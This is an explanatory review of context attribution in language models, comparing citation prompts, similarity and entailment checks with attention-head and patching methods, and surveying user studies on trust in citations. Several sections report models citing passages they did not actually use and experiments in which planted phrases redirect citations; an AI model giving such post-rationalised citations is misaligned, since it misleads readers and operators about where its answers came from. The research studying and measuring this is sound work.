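# Tracing a language model's answer to its source text: internal attribution compared with post-hoc methods

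## Deciding what an attribution has to show

Context attribution is the task of finding out which parts of a supplied text led a language model to give a particular answer. A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, at each step choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. People often give the model documents along with their question, such as a contract or a meeting transcript. This supplied text is the *context*. A context attribution method scores pieces of the context, called *sources*, by how much each one led the model to the answer. A source can be a word, a sentence or a whole passage.

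The person asking the question does not have to choose the documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system searches a collection for passages related to the question and adds the best matches to the model's context before the model answers. Extractive question answering is a narrower task, in which the model answers with words taken directly from the context. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (Basu, Morariu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with open-ended answering, where the words of the answer may not appear in the documents. Much of the research on attribution uses extractive question answering because the text contains a definite place that a good attribution should point to.

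### Where an answer can come from

A model that receives a document may still answer without using it, because training has stored many facts in the model's numerical weights. Researchers call these stored facts *parametric memory*. Basu and colleagues list three possibilities for an extractive question: the model answers from the context, entirely from parametric memory, or by interpolating between the two.

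The mixed case includes single words as well as long answers with some sentences from each origin. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) describes earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, who traced both kinds of knowledge through a model. They found that the two kinds take largely separate routes and that both persist, without one directly suppressing the other. Both can therefore support the same word at once.

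Brink and colleagues use the case of Air Canada to show why attribution matters. The airline's chatbot promised a customer a refund under a bereavement-fare rule that did not exist, and the airline was held responsible for the misinformation. If its staff had been able to see where the chatbot's statement came from, they could have compared it with the official policy. Retrieval alone would not have been enough, because it gives the model evidence but cannot guarantee that the model uses it.

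### What a pointer is worth to a reader

Anyone can check an answer by reading all the documents. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call this tedious in *ContextCite*, which is a fair description for several news articles, but reading hundreds of pages is impractical. Basu and colleagues give the example of someone asking what Sarah Miller said at an all-hands meeting. The answer is in one part of the transcript, so a pointer to that part saves them from reading the rest.

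Commercial products such as ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM already attach inline citations to their statements, and clicking a citation opens the file. But *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that the user still has to decide whether the cited passage supports the statement.

Evidence that pointers to source passages help readers is thin and somewhat mixed. In a user study reported in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people judged answers drawn from police, legal, scientific and financial documents and rated the source passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness. That rating measures satisfaction, and satisfied readers can still misjudge an answer. *HoT* (2025), which tested answers with highlighted supporting facts, also measured behaviour. Over 240 cases, people with highlights reached a verdict about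 15 seconds sooner, or nearly 25% faster, but they were also more likely to accept the answer. This helps when the answer is correct but makes readers more likely to miss the errors that checking is meant to catch.

One of the eight participants in the first study complained instead that the passages looked "more like a search result than provenance". A pointer might show text related to the answer, as a search result does, or it might explain why the model gave that answer, as the participant expected of provenance.

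### Support and contribution

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named and defined corroborative and contributive attribution in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution finds sources that **support** a statement. A source supports a statement if it contains the statement word for word, or if the statement fairly paraphrases it or follows from it. The definition doesn't depend on the model, so the same sources would support the statement if a different model or a person had written it.

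*Contributive* attribution, or **contribution**, is a measure of how important a source was to what a particular model produced. It always requires a comparison with a case in which the source is missing. Worledge and colleagues offer two ways to make the comparison. One is to measure the change in the model's loss, a number that rises as the model assigns the answer a lower probability. The other is to check whether the meaning of the answer changes. Suppose a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. If it would give 3,475,000 metres without the source, the meaning is the same and the source does not count as contributing. If it would say only "at least 3,000 kilometres", the source does count. Work on context attribution has mostly used the first method, so a high score can reflect a change in probability without a change in meaning.

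Worledge and colleagues restrict contribution to training data in their main text, which causes a good deal of confusion because "data attribution" now has two senses. *Training-data attribution* traces an output to the examples from which the model learned. Its missing-source case is a model trained without the example, so the direct test requires retraining. *Context attribution* traces an output to the text supplied with the question. Its direct test is to run the same model on a context that lacks the source, which takes much less computation. An appendix by Worledge and colleagues sketches this extension, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) treats the two as separate fields. Someone checking an answer against documents needs context attribution, so we consider only that kind here and discuss training only as the origin of parametric memory.

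Some uses need both support and contribution. Worledge and colleagues mention legal drafting, where a lawyer wants to know whether the document complies with local law (support) and which earlier documents the model borrowed its concepts from (contribution).

A source can contribute to a statement without supporting it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a model that misreads a fact in the context and writes something false. A method that looks for support may return nothing, while one that looks for contribution would return the misread sentence, which is what the person checking would want to see. A source can also support a statement it had no part in producing, as when a model answers from what it learned in training and attaches a fitting reference. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, and trace up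 to 57% of the citations they tested to it.

### The Space Needle in New York

An example from Basu and colleagues shows the difference. They took factual questions, had a language model write a short passage around each, and then replaced the answer in the passage with a similar but false one. One question is where the Space Needle is. Any large model has learned that the tower is in Seattle, but the altered passage places it in New York.

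Suppose the model answers "New York". It is very unlikely to have learned that in training, so the answer almost certainly came from the passage, which also supports it. The answer is still false, so neither support nor contribution shows that an answer is true. If the passage mentions New York in several sentences, we can't tell from the answer alone which of them contributed to it.

"Seattle" contradicts the passage, and no source supports it. The name came from the model's parametric memory. But the passage's description of the tower might well have made "Seattle" more probable, even though the passage names another city. Only a comparison with the model's answer without the passage could settle that.

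A model might also answer "Portland", which neither the passage nor the facts support. The conflict between the passage and the facts may or may not have caused that answer. Or the model might write that the passage gives New York but the tower is in Seattle. The two halves of that sentence have different origins and need separate attributions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' definitions allow this because they apply to any continuous span of the response that the user selects.

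When the true passage is restored, the model answers "Seattle", and a reader who checks the citation finds that the passage supports the answer. This case is the least informative of all, because the model would very likely have given the same answer without the passage. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) states the problem formally. *S* is the true origin of the answer, either context or parametric memory, and *O* = (*q*, *c*, *y*) is the record of question, context and answer. If a process that reads the passage and a process that recalls the fact would produce the same records equally often, no calculation on *O* can recover *S*. Recovering it requires changing the input or looking inside the model.

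Changing the passage gives some idea of how often a model's answer can match a passage without depending on it. Yu and colleagues selected 120 questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, already answered without a passage. When given a passage that agreed with its answer, the model repeated that answer on 119 of them. When the passage was altered to name something else, the model followed it on 75 questions, kept its original answer on 37, and gave some other answer on 8. So for nearly a third of the questions, the altered passage did not change the model's answer, although these cases had looked like the others when the passage agreed. The proportion depends heavily on the material, however. On a second dataset, the same model followed the altered passage on 734 of 779 questions.

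The altered passage still does not show where the original "Seattle" came from. It shows what the model does with different evidence, and a model might well treat a surprising passage differently from an unsurprising one. Asking the model does not help much either. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had models name the capital of France with either a supporting or an irrelevant document in the context. The models answered "Paris" both times, and reported the document as their source when it was supporting and their own knowledge when it was irrelevant. These reports are plausible, but the experiments leave open whether such a report reflects the use of the document or merely the presence of a suitable one.

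The agreeing passage also raises a problem for the idea of contribution. Removing the passage leaves "Seattle" almost as probable as before, so a method based on removal gives the passage a score near zero. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, object that such a score can mean either that the passage was irrelevant or that the model had already learned what it contained. Their example is a page of documentation for pandas, a Python library, which correctly says that a certain command works in version 1. The page is the evidence a programmer needs to check the answer, but a system that keeps only high-scoring text would discard it. Trinh and colleagues conclude that a passage that helps towards a correct answer should keep its score whether or not the model had already learned the fact.

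*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a source as influential if removing it would substantially change the output, and by that definition the low score is correct. The disagreement is partly about purpose. Someone looking for evidence is better served by a search for supporting text than by a method that hides the pandas page. The low score is useful to someone who wants to know whether the answer depended on the document, because it shows that it did not. But it doesn't show that the model made no use of the passage, since if two causes are each sufficient to produce the output, removing one changes nothing.

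### The parts of a transformer

Any test of contribution that goes beyond the answer's text uses quantities inside the model or the probabilities it computes. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a few of their parts come up throughout the subject.

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the context, the question and the answer so far in place. Such products become tiny, so researchers work with the *log-probability*, the logarithm of the product, which is a sum:

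log *p*(answer) = log *p*(token 1) + log *p*(token 2 | token 1) + …

A source's effect is usually measured by how much this log-probability drops when the source is removed. Suppose the model gives "New York" a probability of 0.80 with the altered passage and 0.01 without it. The log-probability then drops by log 0.80 − log 0.01, or about 4.4 with natural logarithms. A drop near zero would mean that the passage had little effect on the probability.

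The model processes text through a stack of *layers*; Llama-3.1-8B has 32. Each token carries a list of numbers, the *residual stream*, from layer to layer, and every layer adds something to it. Two kinds of component make these additions. An *attention head* moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights that sum to one across that token and all earlier ones, then adds in information from those positions in proportion to their weights. This is how information about "New York" in the passage can reach the position where the model is about to write its answer. Each layer has many heads, which do different jobs. The other component, the *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the information at each position separately.

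Each token enters the model as a list of numbers. The *gradient* of the answer's log-probability with respect to those numbers is the rate at which the log-probability would change if they changed slightly. A large gradient at "New York" suggests that the answer is sensitive to that token. But the gradient estimates the effect of a very small change, so it may not predict the effect of deleting a whole sentence.

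### Internal and post-hoc methods

Researchers commonly divide attribution methods into *internal* methods, which read scores from components the model uses while answering, mainly attention heads, and *post-hoc* methods, which run a further procedure after the model has answered. This division is convenient, but it conflates when the scores arise with what access to the model a method requires.

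| Method | When the scores arise | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of selected attention heads | While the model answers | Access to the model's internals, and a search for suitable heads beforehand |
| Gradients | Afterwards | Access to the model's weights, and a backward computation through the layers |
| Removing sources | Afterwards | Further runs of the model, and the probability of the original answer in each |
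| Asking the model in a second prompt | Afterwards | The ability to send another prompt |
| Similarity search | Afterwards | The text of the answer and the context |

Gradients don't fit neatly into either category. They are computed after the answer, as in post-hoc methods, but they require the same access to the model's internals as attention weights. Someone who uses a model only through a chat window can obtain neither. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry add that gradients take considerable extra computation and memory.

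Internal methods also rely on post-hoc work. A model computes attention weights as it answers, but someone must first find out offline which heads to read. Basu and colleagues identify theirs on a specially built set of altered passages like the one about the Space Needle. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry learn a coefficient for every head from the measured effects of removing text in a set of training examples. Their method reads only attention weights when it scores a new answer, but a post-hoc procedure has determined how much each weight counts. The attention weights can also be read after the answer is finished, by feeding it back through the model.

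Using a second prompt, running a similarity search and removing a sentence are all post-hoc methods, but only removing a sentence directly tests whether it contributed to the answer. A similarity search compares the answer with the passages without using the model that wrote it, so at best it finds text that supports the answer. If the context contained the true Space Needle passage, the search would point to the sentence about Seattle even if the model had answered entirely from memory.

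## Asking the model for citations and checking them against the text

Most people who check an answer cannot see the model's attention weights or gradients, but they can use four checks that need little more than the answer, any citations that came with it, and the documents. They can ask the model to cite passages as it writes, or prompt it afterwards to name its evidence. They can also use a separate program to find the source sentence closest in meaning to each sentence of the answer, or to judge whether a passage implies a claim. These checks require few resources and are often useful, but none of them measures how much a passage contributed to the answer.

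### How the four checks work

For inline citations, the system numbers the retrieved passages and instructs the model to write a passage's number after each statement that relies on it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, told their models to answer only from five numbered passages, to end every sentence with exactly one citation, and to reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer. A model writes one token at a time, so it has already written the statement when it chooses the citation number.

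Some systems separate the two steps further. Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from documents, first predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite. It then writes an answer without citations, and finally one with citations. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues examined about 1,430 of its answers in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), the conference version of their 2024 paper. The model never cited a document that it had not received, but in 522 answers it cited fewer documents than it had just selected for citation. This may only mean that it selected too many, but it shows that the documents a model selects can differ from those it cites. An inline citation identifies the passage the model named, which a reader can open to check whether it supports the statement.

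Even if an answer arrived without citations, the user can send the question, the answer and the passages back to the model in a second prompt and ask which passages support the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes 16 people who used ChatGPT to answer factual questions in June 2024. They received sources in 17 of 48 tasks at first, and in 30 of 47 after seeing example prompts, such as one that asked for sources. In a second prompt, the model has its own answer as part of the input and can look for a passage that fits, as it could for an answer written by a person. The reply may well point to good evidence, but it comes from a new run of the model and doesn't record what happened in the earlier one.

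A similarity check uses an embedding model, a program that turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. If *u* is the list for a sentence of the answer and *v* the list for a source sentence, the usual score is their cosine similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The program cites the source sentence with the highest score, so every statement gets a citation unless someone sets a minimum score. A high score shows only that two sentences are related, so "The Space Needle is in Seattle" may score very highly against its denial, "The Space Needle is not in Seattle".

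An entailment model handles that problem better. It takes the passage as a premise and the claim as a hypothesis, and estimates whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers use these judgements to compute citation precision, the share of citations whose passage supports the claim, and citation recall, the share of claims with a correct citation.

The result depends on how someone words the claim. Half of the phrases to which Command R+ attached citations were no longer than about four tokens. One was the word "tallest", in an answer about penguins. Someone has to write out the full claim, that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world, before an entailment model can judge it. Averages can mislead too. When asked how long a character called Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*, the model attached five citations to the words "novel" and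 "the choice" and none to "three months". If all five were correct, the answer would have a precision of 100% even though the fact the user asked for had no citation.

When people have already marked the right evidence for a question, a program can compare the model's citations with their choices. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) did this for 7,405 questions that each require facts from two documents. Their small, 3-billion-parameter model scored 71.55% on citing the right documents but answered only 53.53% of the questions correctly, so it sometimes cited the right evidence but answered incorrectly. For one question, removing a cited document changed the output only slightly, and less than removing any of seven uncited documents did. This is weak evidence, because they set the threshold for calling a document influential separately for each question, so that about half of the documents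 would meet it.

### How a correct citation can be unfaithful

Wallat and colleagues call a citation *faithful* if the cited document was in the model's context, supports the claim, and had a causal effect on it. The entailment model tests only for support, so it will accept a post-rationalised citation, such as one to a passage that places the Space Needle in Seattle when the language model had recalled "Seattle" from parametric memory.

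Adding a citation after the answer makes the problem worse. Some systems write the answer first and then search for evidence. Others give the model documents before it answers but run a separate search for citations afterwards. Wallat and colleagues describe both as "unfaithful to the model by design", because the search has no information about how the model reached its answer. A citation that the model writes itself might be faithful, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

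The definition suggests some tests. If someone changes the relevant information in a cited document, either the statement or the way the model arrives at it should change. If someone adds an irrelevant document and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too. Wallat and colleagues based their experiment on the second test, because the first would require seeing the model's internal process.

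### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

In one experiment, researchers gave Command R+ questions that real users had asked, with five Wikipedia passages for each. After the model answered, they took a short cited phrase from the answer, added it to the end of another document and ran the model again. For a question about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, they added "Carl Weathers" to the end of an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon article alongside the two documents it had cited before.

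Wallat and colleagues counted only the runs in which the original phrase reappeared in the answer (63–70% of the total). When the altered document came from an unrelated question, the model cited it for that phrase in 12% of runs (116 of 936). The rate was 57% (273 of 476) for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% (290 of 525) for documents it had cited for something else.

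The 57% is the rate at which pasted words attracted a citation in the most susceptible group. It does not estimate how many of the model's ordinary citations are post-rationalised, although the paper's abstract could easily be read that way. The altered documents also do not support the claim, so these citations are incorrect as well as unfaithful. Extending the result to correct citations requires assuming that the model chooses them by the same matching of words, which is plausible but not tested by the experiment.

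The 2025 version of the paper includes runs in which the model received only the altered document, to check whether the pasted phrase gave the document enough information to support the claim. In the group with the 57% rate, the model repeated the original statement in 57 of 273 runs, compared with 111 of 273 when it received the documents it had originally cited. Most of the altered documents evidently could not supply the answer by themselves, but the check is noisy because the model repeated the statement less than half the time even with the original sources.

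Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment in September 2026 and added a control. They ran the model on the same context with and without the planted words, and subtracted:

attributable rate = *P*(cite | planted) − *P*(cite | not planted)

For a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited, the control rate is necessarily zero, because deleting the planted words restores the original prompt, and a model that always picks its most probable token will then repeat its original answer. For passages from unrelated questions, the rate had to be measured, and the models cited such a passage in only 17 of 7,625 runs with nothing planted.

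The control mattered most for passages that the answer had already cited elsewhere. The model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 79–90% of the time with the planted words and 100% of the time without them, because the experimenters had selected passages that the model already cited. This does not overturn the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found, because they had counted citations for the particular phrase. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations in the matching sentence, they found attributable rates of 11–20% for these passages.

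In their main test, Khan and Bhuyan copied four consecutive words from the model's answer into a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited. One question asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in the context.

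The citation moved in this way for 52 of 371 claims (14%) on Natural Questions, the dataset that Wallat and colleagues had used. This is far below 57%, but the two rates are not comparable because Khan and Bhuyan used a smaller model, did not discard runs in which the phrase failed to reappear, and allowed only one citation per sentence. Because of that limit, Qwen could cite the altered document only by dropping the good one. Command R+ cited three documents per statement on average, so it could add the altered document without dropping any.

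Khan and Bhuyan also compared Qwen with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*. In this method, a program rewards the model when its final answer matches a reference. They didn't find that training the agents to search for evidence also taught them to cite it faithfully. The table gives the attributable rate for each model.

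| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ detectably from the original model. R-Search had a higher rate on all four datasets, but only the difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant, at 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). The experiment could reliably detect differences of about 7 points, so it may have missed a smaller effect of training. The likely explanation is that the rewards depended on the answers and, for R-Search, also on steps of the search, but never on whether a citation was faithful. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding a penalty for citations that follow planted words.

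This comparison is weak evidence of how the agents cite when they search for themselves. They had learned to run their own searches over several steps, but here they received five fixed passages and had to answer immediately. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the original model.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another way to read the whole experiment. The prompt told the models to answer from the passages, and after the planting, the altered passage contained the words of the answer, so a model that cites it might be following the instruction clumsily. Checking the cases by hand would help to settle this, which they have not done. A moved citation also doesn't show that the answer came from memory. Qwen could have read Ledger's name in the article about him and then cited the television episode. The experiment does establish that a few matching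 words can be enough to redirect a citation.

### How one model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find out what leads a model to write a citation at all. They ran short factual questions from the PopQA dataset twice each, once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda," and once with a distractor, a randomly chosen factual sentence with the same structure. In both runs, they instructed the model to use and cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

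After the answer, the model could begin a citation with an opening square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. Van Dort and Heuss compared the two options by subtracting the full stop's *logit* from the bracket's. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. A positive difference means the model is more likely to begin a citation than to end the sentence.

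They then used *activation patching*, which copies the output of one component from one run into the other and measures how far the preference moves:

score = (patched difference − distractor difference) / (relevant difference − distractor difference)

Suppose the difference is 4 with the relevant document and −4 with the distractor. If copying one attention head's output from the relevant run into the distractor run raises the difference from −4 to −2, the score is 2/8, or 0.25, meaning that the copied output restored a quarter of the preference for citing. Van Dort and Heuss also copied outputs from the distractor run into the relevant run, to find components whose disruption makes the citation disappear.

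The process begins in layer 0, the earliest layer, where an MLP adds information to the word "Uganda" in the document. This information then passes to "Uganda" in the question. The question's wording is the same in both runs, but copying the activation at that second "Uganda" was enough to restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the activation marks Uganda as something the document also mentions. This would be a shallow reason to cite, since a document can mention Uganda without naming its capital. But a randomly chosen distractor will usually lack both the name and the fact. A distractor about Uganda's climate would test more directly whether the name alone is enough.

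Many attention heads and MLPs in layers 10 to 20 each contribute a little, but L15H8 (head 8 in layer 15) stands out. Replacing its output with its output from the distractor run removed more than 60% of the preference for citing. In the other direction, restoring a single component typically recovered only 10–30%. This difference suggests that several conditions must hold at once for the model to cite.

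The decision to cite happens at the end of the answer, where an MLP in layer 16 and later components such as head L24H13 raise the logit of the bracket relative to the full stop. If the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it, we would expect the model's representation of the answer to be among the strongest influences on this decision. Van Dort and Heuss report that it was not. They conclude that the citation can come from a separate process that runs alongside the one producing the answer. However, they did not map the components that produce the answer, so the two processes may overlap.

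They next tried to control citations by multiplying the outputs of the components they had found. For components with scores above 0.10, multiplying by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. For those with scores above 0.20, multiplying by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations, with a small loss in correct answers. Thirteen cases are very few, but both changes went in the expected direction.

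On the full PopQA set, strengthening the components produced more citations when the document was relevant and slightly more when it was not. A factor of 1.1 gave the best compromise. The components seem to control how readily the model cites in general, rather than indicate that it used the document.

The same components also had some effect on 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, which require several documents. The share of answers that cited all the required documents and no others rose from 0.1% to 2.4% at a factor of 1.2. At 1.3, the number with both a correct answer and correct citations rose from 4 to 124, which is still less than 2% of the questions. Some answers named a document in words instead of using brackets, so the count may be too low.

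These results come from one fairly small model. The patching used questions that all had the same sentence template, and the model was clearly more likely to cite than to stop in one run, and to stop than to cite in the other. The two-token measure cannot always distinguish a component that promotes the bracket from one that suppresses the full stop. Patching shows which components matter, but it does not trace the connections between them. A larger model that cites several passages in a long answer may work quite differently.

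### What citations do for readers

An unfaithful citation may still help someone judge an answer, so how readers use citations also matters. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Each participant saw no citations, one or five. Mean trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Some participants unknowingly received citations taken at random from other people's questions. In their regression, a relevant citation raised trust by 0.39 points and a random one by about 0.13.

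Participants checked citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), which meant only hovering over the citation number to see the web address. Those who checked reported lower trust, but the study doesn't show whether checking lowered their trust or doubt led them to check. After checking a random citation, people trusted the answer about as much as one with no citation.

Trust in a model is useful only if people trust its correct answers more than its wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* tested this in its main experiment, which used 308 people and difficult yes-or-no or two-choice questions. When the chatbot was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources reduced agreement with it from 78.2% to 68.2%. When it was right, sources raised agreement from 67.2% to 73.4%. Sources helped in both cases, but most people still accepted the wrong answers.

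In that experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be because those who did were more careful. Even so, 45 people wrote that they had rejected the chatbot's answer because a source contradicted it.

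Neither experiment used faithful citations, since the sources had played no part in producing the answers. Ding and colleagues sent each finished answer to Google and attached the top results. In the other study, the answers came from ChatGPT and the sources from Perplexity, a separate search service. The sources still helped people catch errors, which is good evidence that readers often need only a source that supports the answer. The planted phrases don't count against this view, because a reader checking for support would probably notice that a summary of a Batman episode doesn't mention *The Dark Knight*.

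But readers may take a citation to mean that the source contributed to the answer as well as supporting it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who used AI chatbots and found that they preferred excerpts to bare links, partly because excerpts take less effort to check. One participant liked an excerpt because "it's saying exactly which part was taken from the source". An excerpt that a similarity search added after the answer was written would look the same. In their survey of 1,000 American users, nearly 95% said they verified answers some but not all of the time, and only 14 said they always did. In a further experiment with 5,151 people, source labels slightly changed first impressions of a chatbot, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct.

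Wallat and colleagues argue that it is hardest to judge whether a document supports an answer in fields such as law and medicine, where the documents are complex. A reader who can't follow a document in detail may rely on its publisher's reputation instead, which is reasonable only if the answer came from the document. Wallat and colleagues propose that when a model has not used the documents, it should cite its own memory or give no citation.

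Contribution also matters to whoever runs the system. Suppose an airline's chatbot states the refund rule correctly and cites the current policy, but takes the rule from memory. Every citation will pass a check for support until the airline changes the policy. The chatbot may then keep giving the old rule, and the check will detect this only after the wrong answers have begun. A test of contribution could have revealed the problem while the answers were still correct.

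## Finding the attention heads that carry the answer from the context

Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of its 32 layers), but few of them have attention weights that are useful for attribution. *HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that most heads attend to nearby tokens or to *sinks*, tokens (often the first in the text) that attract attention regardless of their meaning. Only a few heads copy evidence from far back in the context. Researchers have several methods for finding these heads, and different methods often pick different ones.

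### Passages with a false answer and passages with none

Basu and colleagues built one set of cases to make the model answer from the context and another to make it answer from parametric memory. For each of 1,000 factual questions, the context set has a passage with a similar but false answer, such as the one that places the Space Needle in New York. The memory set replaces the answer with something unrelated in meaning, such as a dash. For example, a passage about Vinson Massif, a mountain in Antarctica, ends by placing it in Africa in the context set. In the memory set, the same passage ends with "in —".

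A model that answers "Antarctica" when the passage has only a dash must have supplied the name itself, although clues such as an icy landscape may have helped. The memory set also covers only passages with a gap where the answer should be. A model might use different components to override a passage that gives a different answer.

Each question also has a corrupted version, with a different subject in the question and a different subject and answer in the passage. The Space Needle passage becomes one that places Big Sur in California. With this input, the model gives "New York" a low probability.

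### Patching a single path

In ordinary activation patching, the model recomputes everything that follows the patched component. If researchers patch a head in layer 12, the change alters the MLP in that layer and every component in later layers, and the final probability reflects all these effects together. *Path patching* isolates one route through the model. The version that Basu and colleagues used measures only what a component adds directly to the output:

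1. Run the model on the clean input (the original question and the altered passage) and on the corrupted input, and store the output of every component in both runs.
2. Return to the clean run and replace the output of one component with its output from the corrupted run.
3. Restore every other component to its clean output, so that nothing else responds to the change.
4. Record the probability of the answer that the model gave in the clean run.

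They patched at the last token position, where the model is about to write its answer. For a component *g* and *N* questions, the score is:

score(*g*) = (1/*N*) Σ [1 − *P*(clean answer, with *g* patched)]

Suppose the model gives "New York" a probability of 0.90 in the clean run, and patching one head lowers it to 0.55. The head scores 0.45 on that question. A head with no effect would still score 0.10, because the formula measures the drop from 1 instead of from the clean-run probability. This doesn't change the ranking of the heads, but it makes each score somewhat larger than the head's actual effect.

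Basu and colleagues then ranked the components and patched the top one, then the top two together, and so on, until the average score reached a chosen threshold. The components patched at that point form the circuit. This greedy selection is simple, but it can miss heads that perform the same function, since corrupting only one of them may have little effect.

The procedure also misses any head that affects the answer only through later components, because step 3 restores those components. To find such heads, Basu and colleagues searched Llama-3-8B again for components that feed into the first circuit. They found a set that scored 0.71, but they found no use for it in attribution.

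### Ten heads for the context, over thirty for memory

On the context set, patching about 10 heads, or 4 to 5 whole attention layers, raised the average score above 0.95 in Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3, three fairly small open models. This means the average probability of the answer fell below 0.05. Corrupting about ten heads is therefore enough to destroy the answer, but the experiment doesn't show that those heads are enough to answer from the context, because they still depend on earlier components that the patching left intact.

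On the memory set, a similarly large effect required more than 30 heads or more than 15 layers, and MLPs mattered more. This is probably because an answer copied from the context reaches the output through a few heads, while a remembered one depends on many components. One exception is the last MLP in Llama-3-8B, in layer 31, which scored 0.9 by itself on the context set. A component in the final layer writes directly to the output, so corrupting it might spoil an answer from any source.

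With 200 questions instead of 1,000, the search selected the same 14 heads in Llama-3-8B, in a slightly different order. Separate searches on questions about countries, capitals and languages selected 14, 13 and 12 of those heads, respectively. A few hundred questions might therefore be enough to set up the method for another model. But all these questions ask for a short fact that appears word for word in the passage, so the results don't show that the same heads would work for other kinds of question.

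Basu and colleagues used randomly chosen circuits in one of their two validations of the context circuit. With these random circuits, the models gave the answers an average probability of only 0.045 to 0.081. This result is hard to interpret because they do not report the corresponding probability for the circuit they found.

The other test is more convincing. They cut the circuit's direct connections to the output while the model answered questions from datasets not used in the search. On NQ-Swap, which pairs real questions with passages containing substituted answers, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.12. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA too, removing the circuit lowered accuracy more than removing a random one. For the memory circuit, they searched on 800 probe questions and tested on the other 200, where accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.21.

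### How far the two circuits overlap

Basu and colleagues describe the overlap between the two circuits as low and present this as evidence that the model uses different components for context and memory. Their appendix lists the components, so readers can check the overlap. In the table, the number of shared heads expected by chance is calculated as if each circuit were drawn at random from the model's 1,024 heads.

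| Model | Heads in context circuit | Heads in memory circuit | Heads in both | Expected by chance | Context layers also in memory circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 14 | 30 | 3 | 0.4 | 7 of 9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14 | 83 | 6 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |
| Phi-3 | 14 | 55 | 4 | 0.8 | 6 of 8 |

The overlap between the context and memory circuits is low for attention heads, since most heads in each context circuit are absent from the memory circuit. It is not low for attention layers, most of which appear in both circuits. In Llama-3-8B, the layer overlap means little because the memory circuit includes all 32 layers and would overlap with any context circuit.

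The shared heads in Llama-3-8B are also among the strongest. L31H7 ranks third in the context circuit and first in the memory circuit, while L17H24 ranks fourth and fifth, respectively. Four of the nine highest-ranked memory heads also belong to the context circuit. So a large contribution from one of these heads does not by itself show that the answer came from the context. The only published version of Basu and colleagues' paper, from February 2025, does not discuss these cases.

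Experiments by Basu and colleagues give better evidence that the two routes can be controlled separately. On the memory set, they multiplied the attention scores at the answer's position in the passage by 10 in the context circuit's top three attention layers. The model then answered from the passage on 92% of the questions. Disabling the main MLPs of the memory circuit made the model answer from the passage on 68%.

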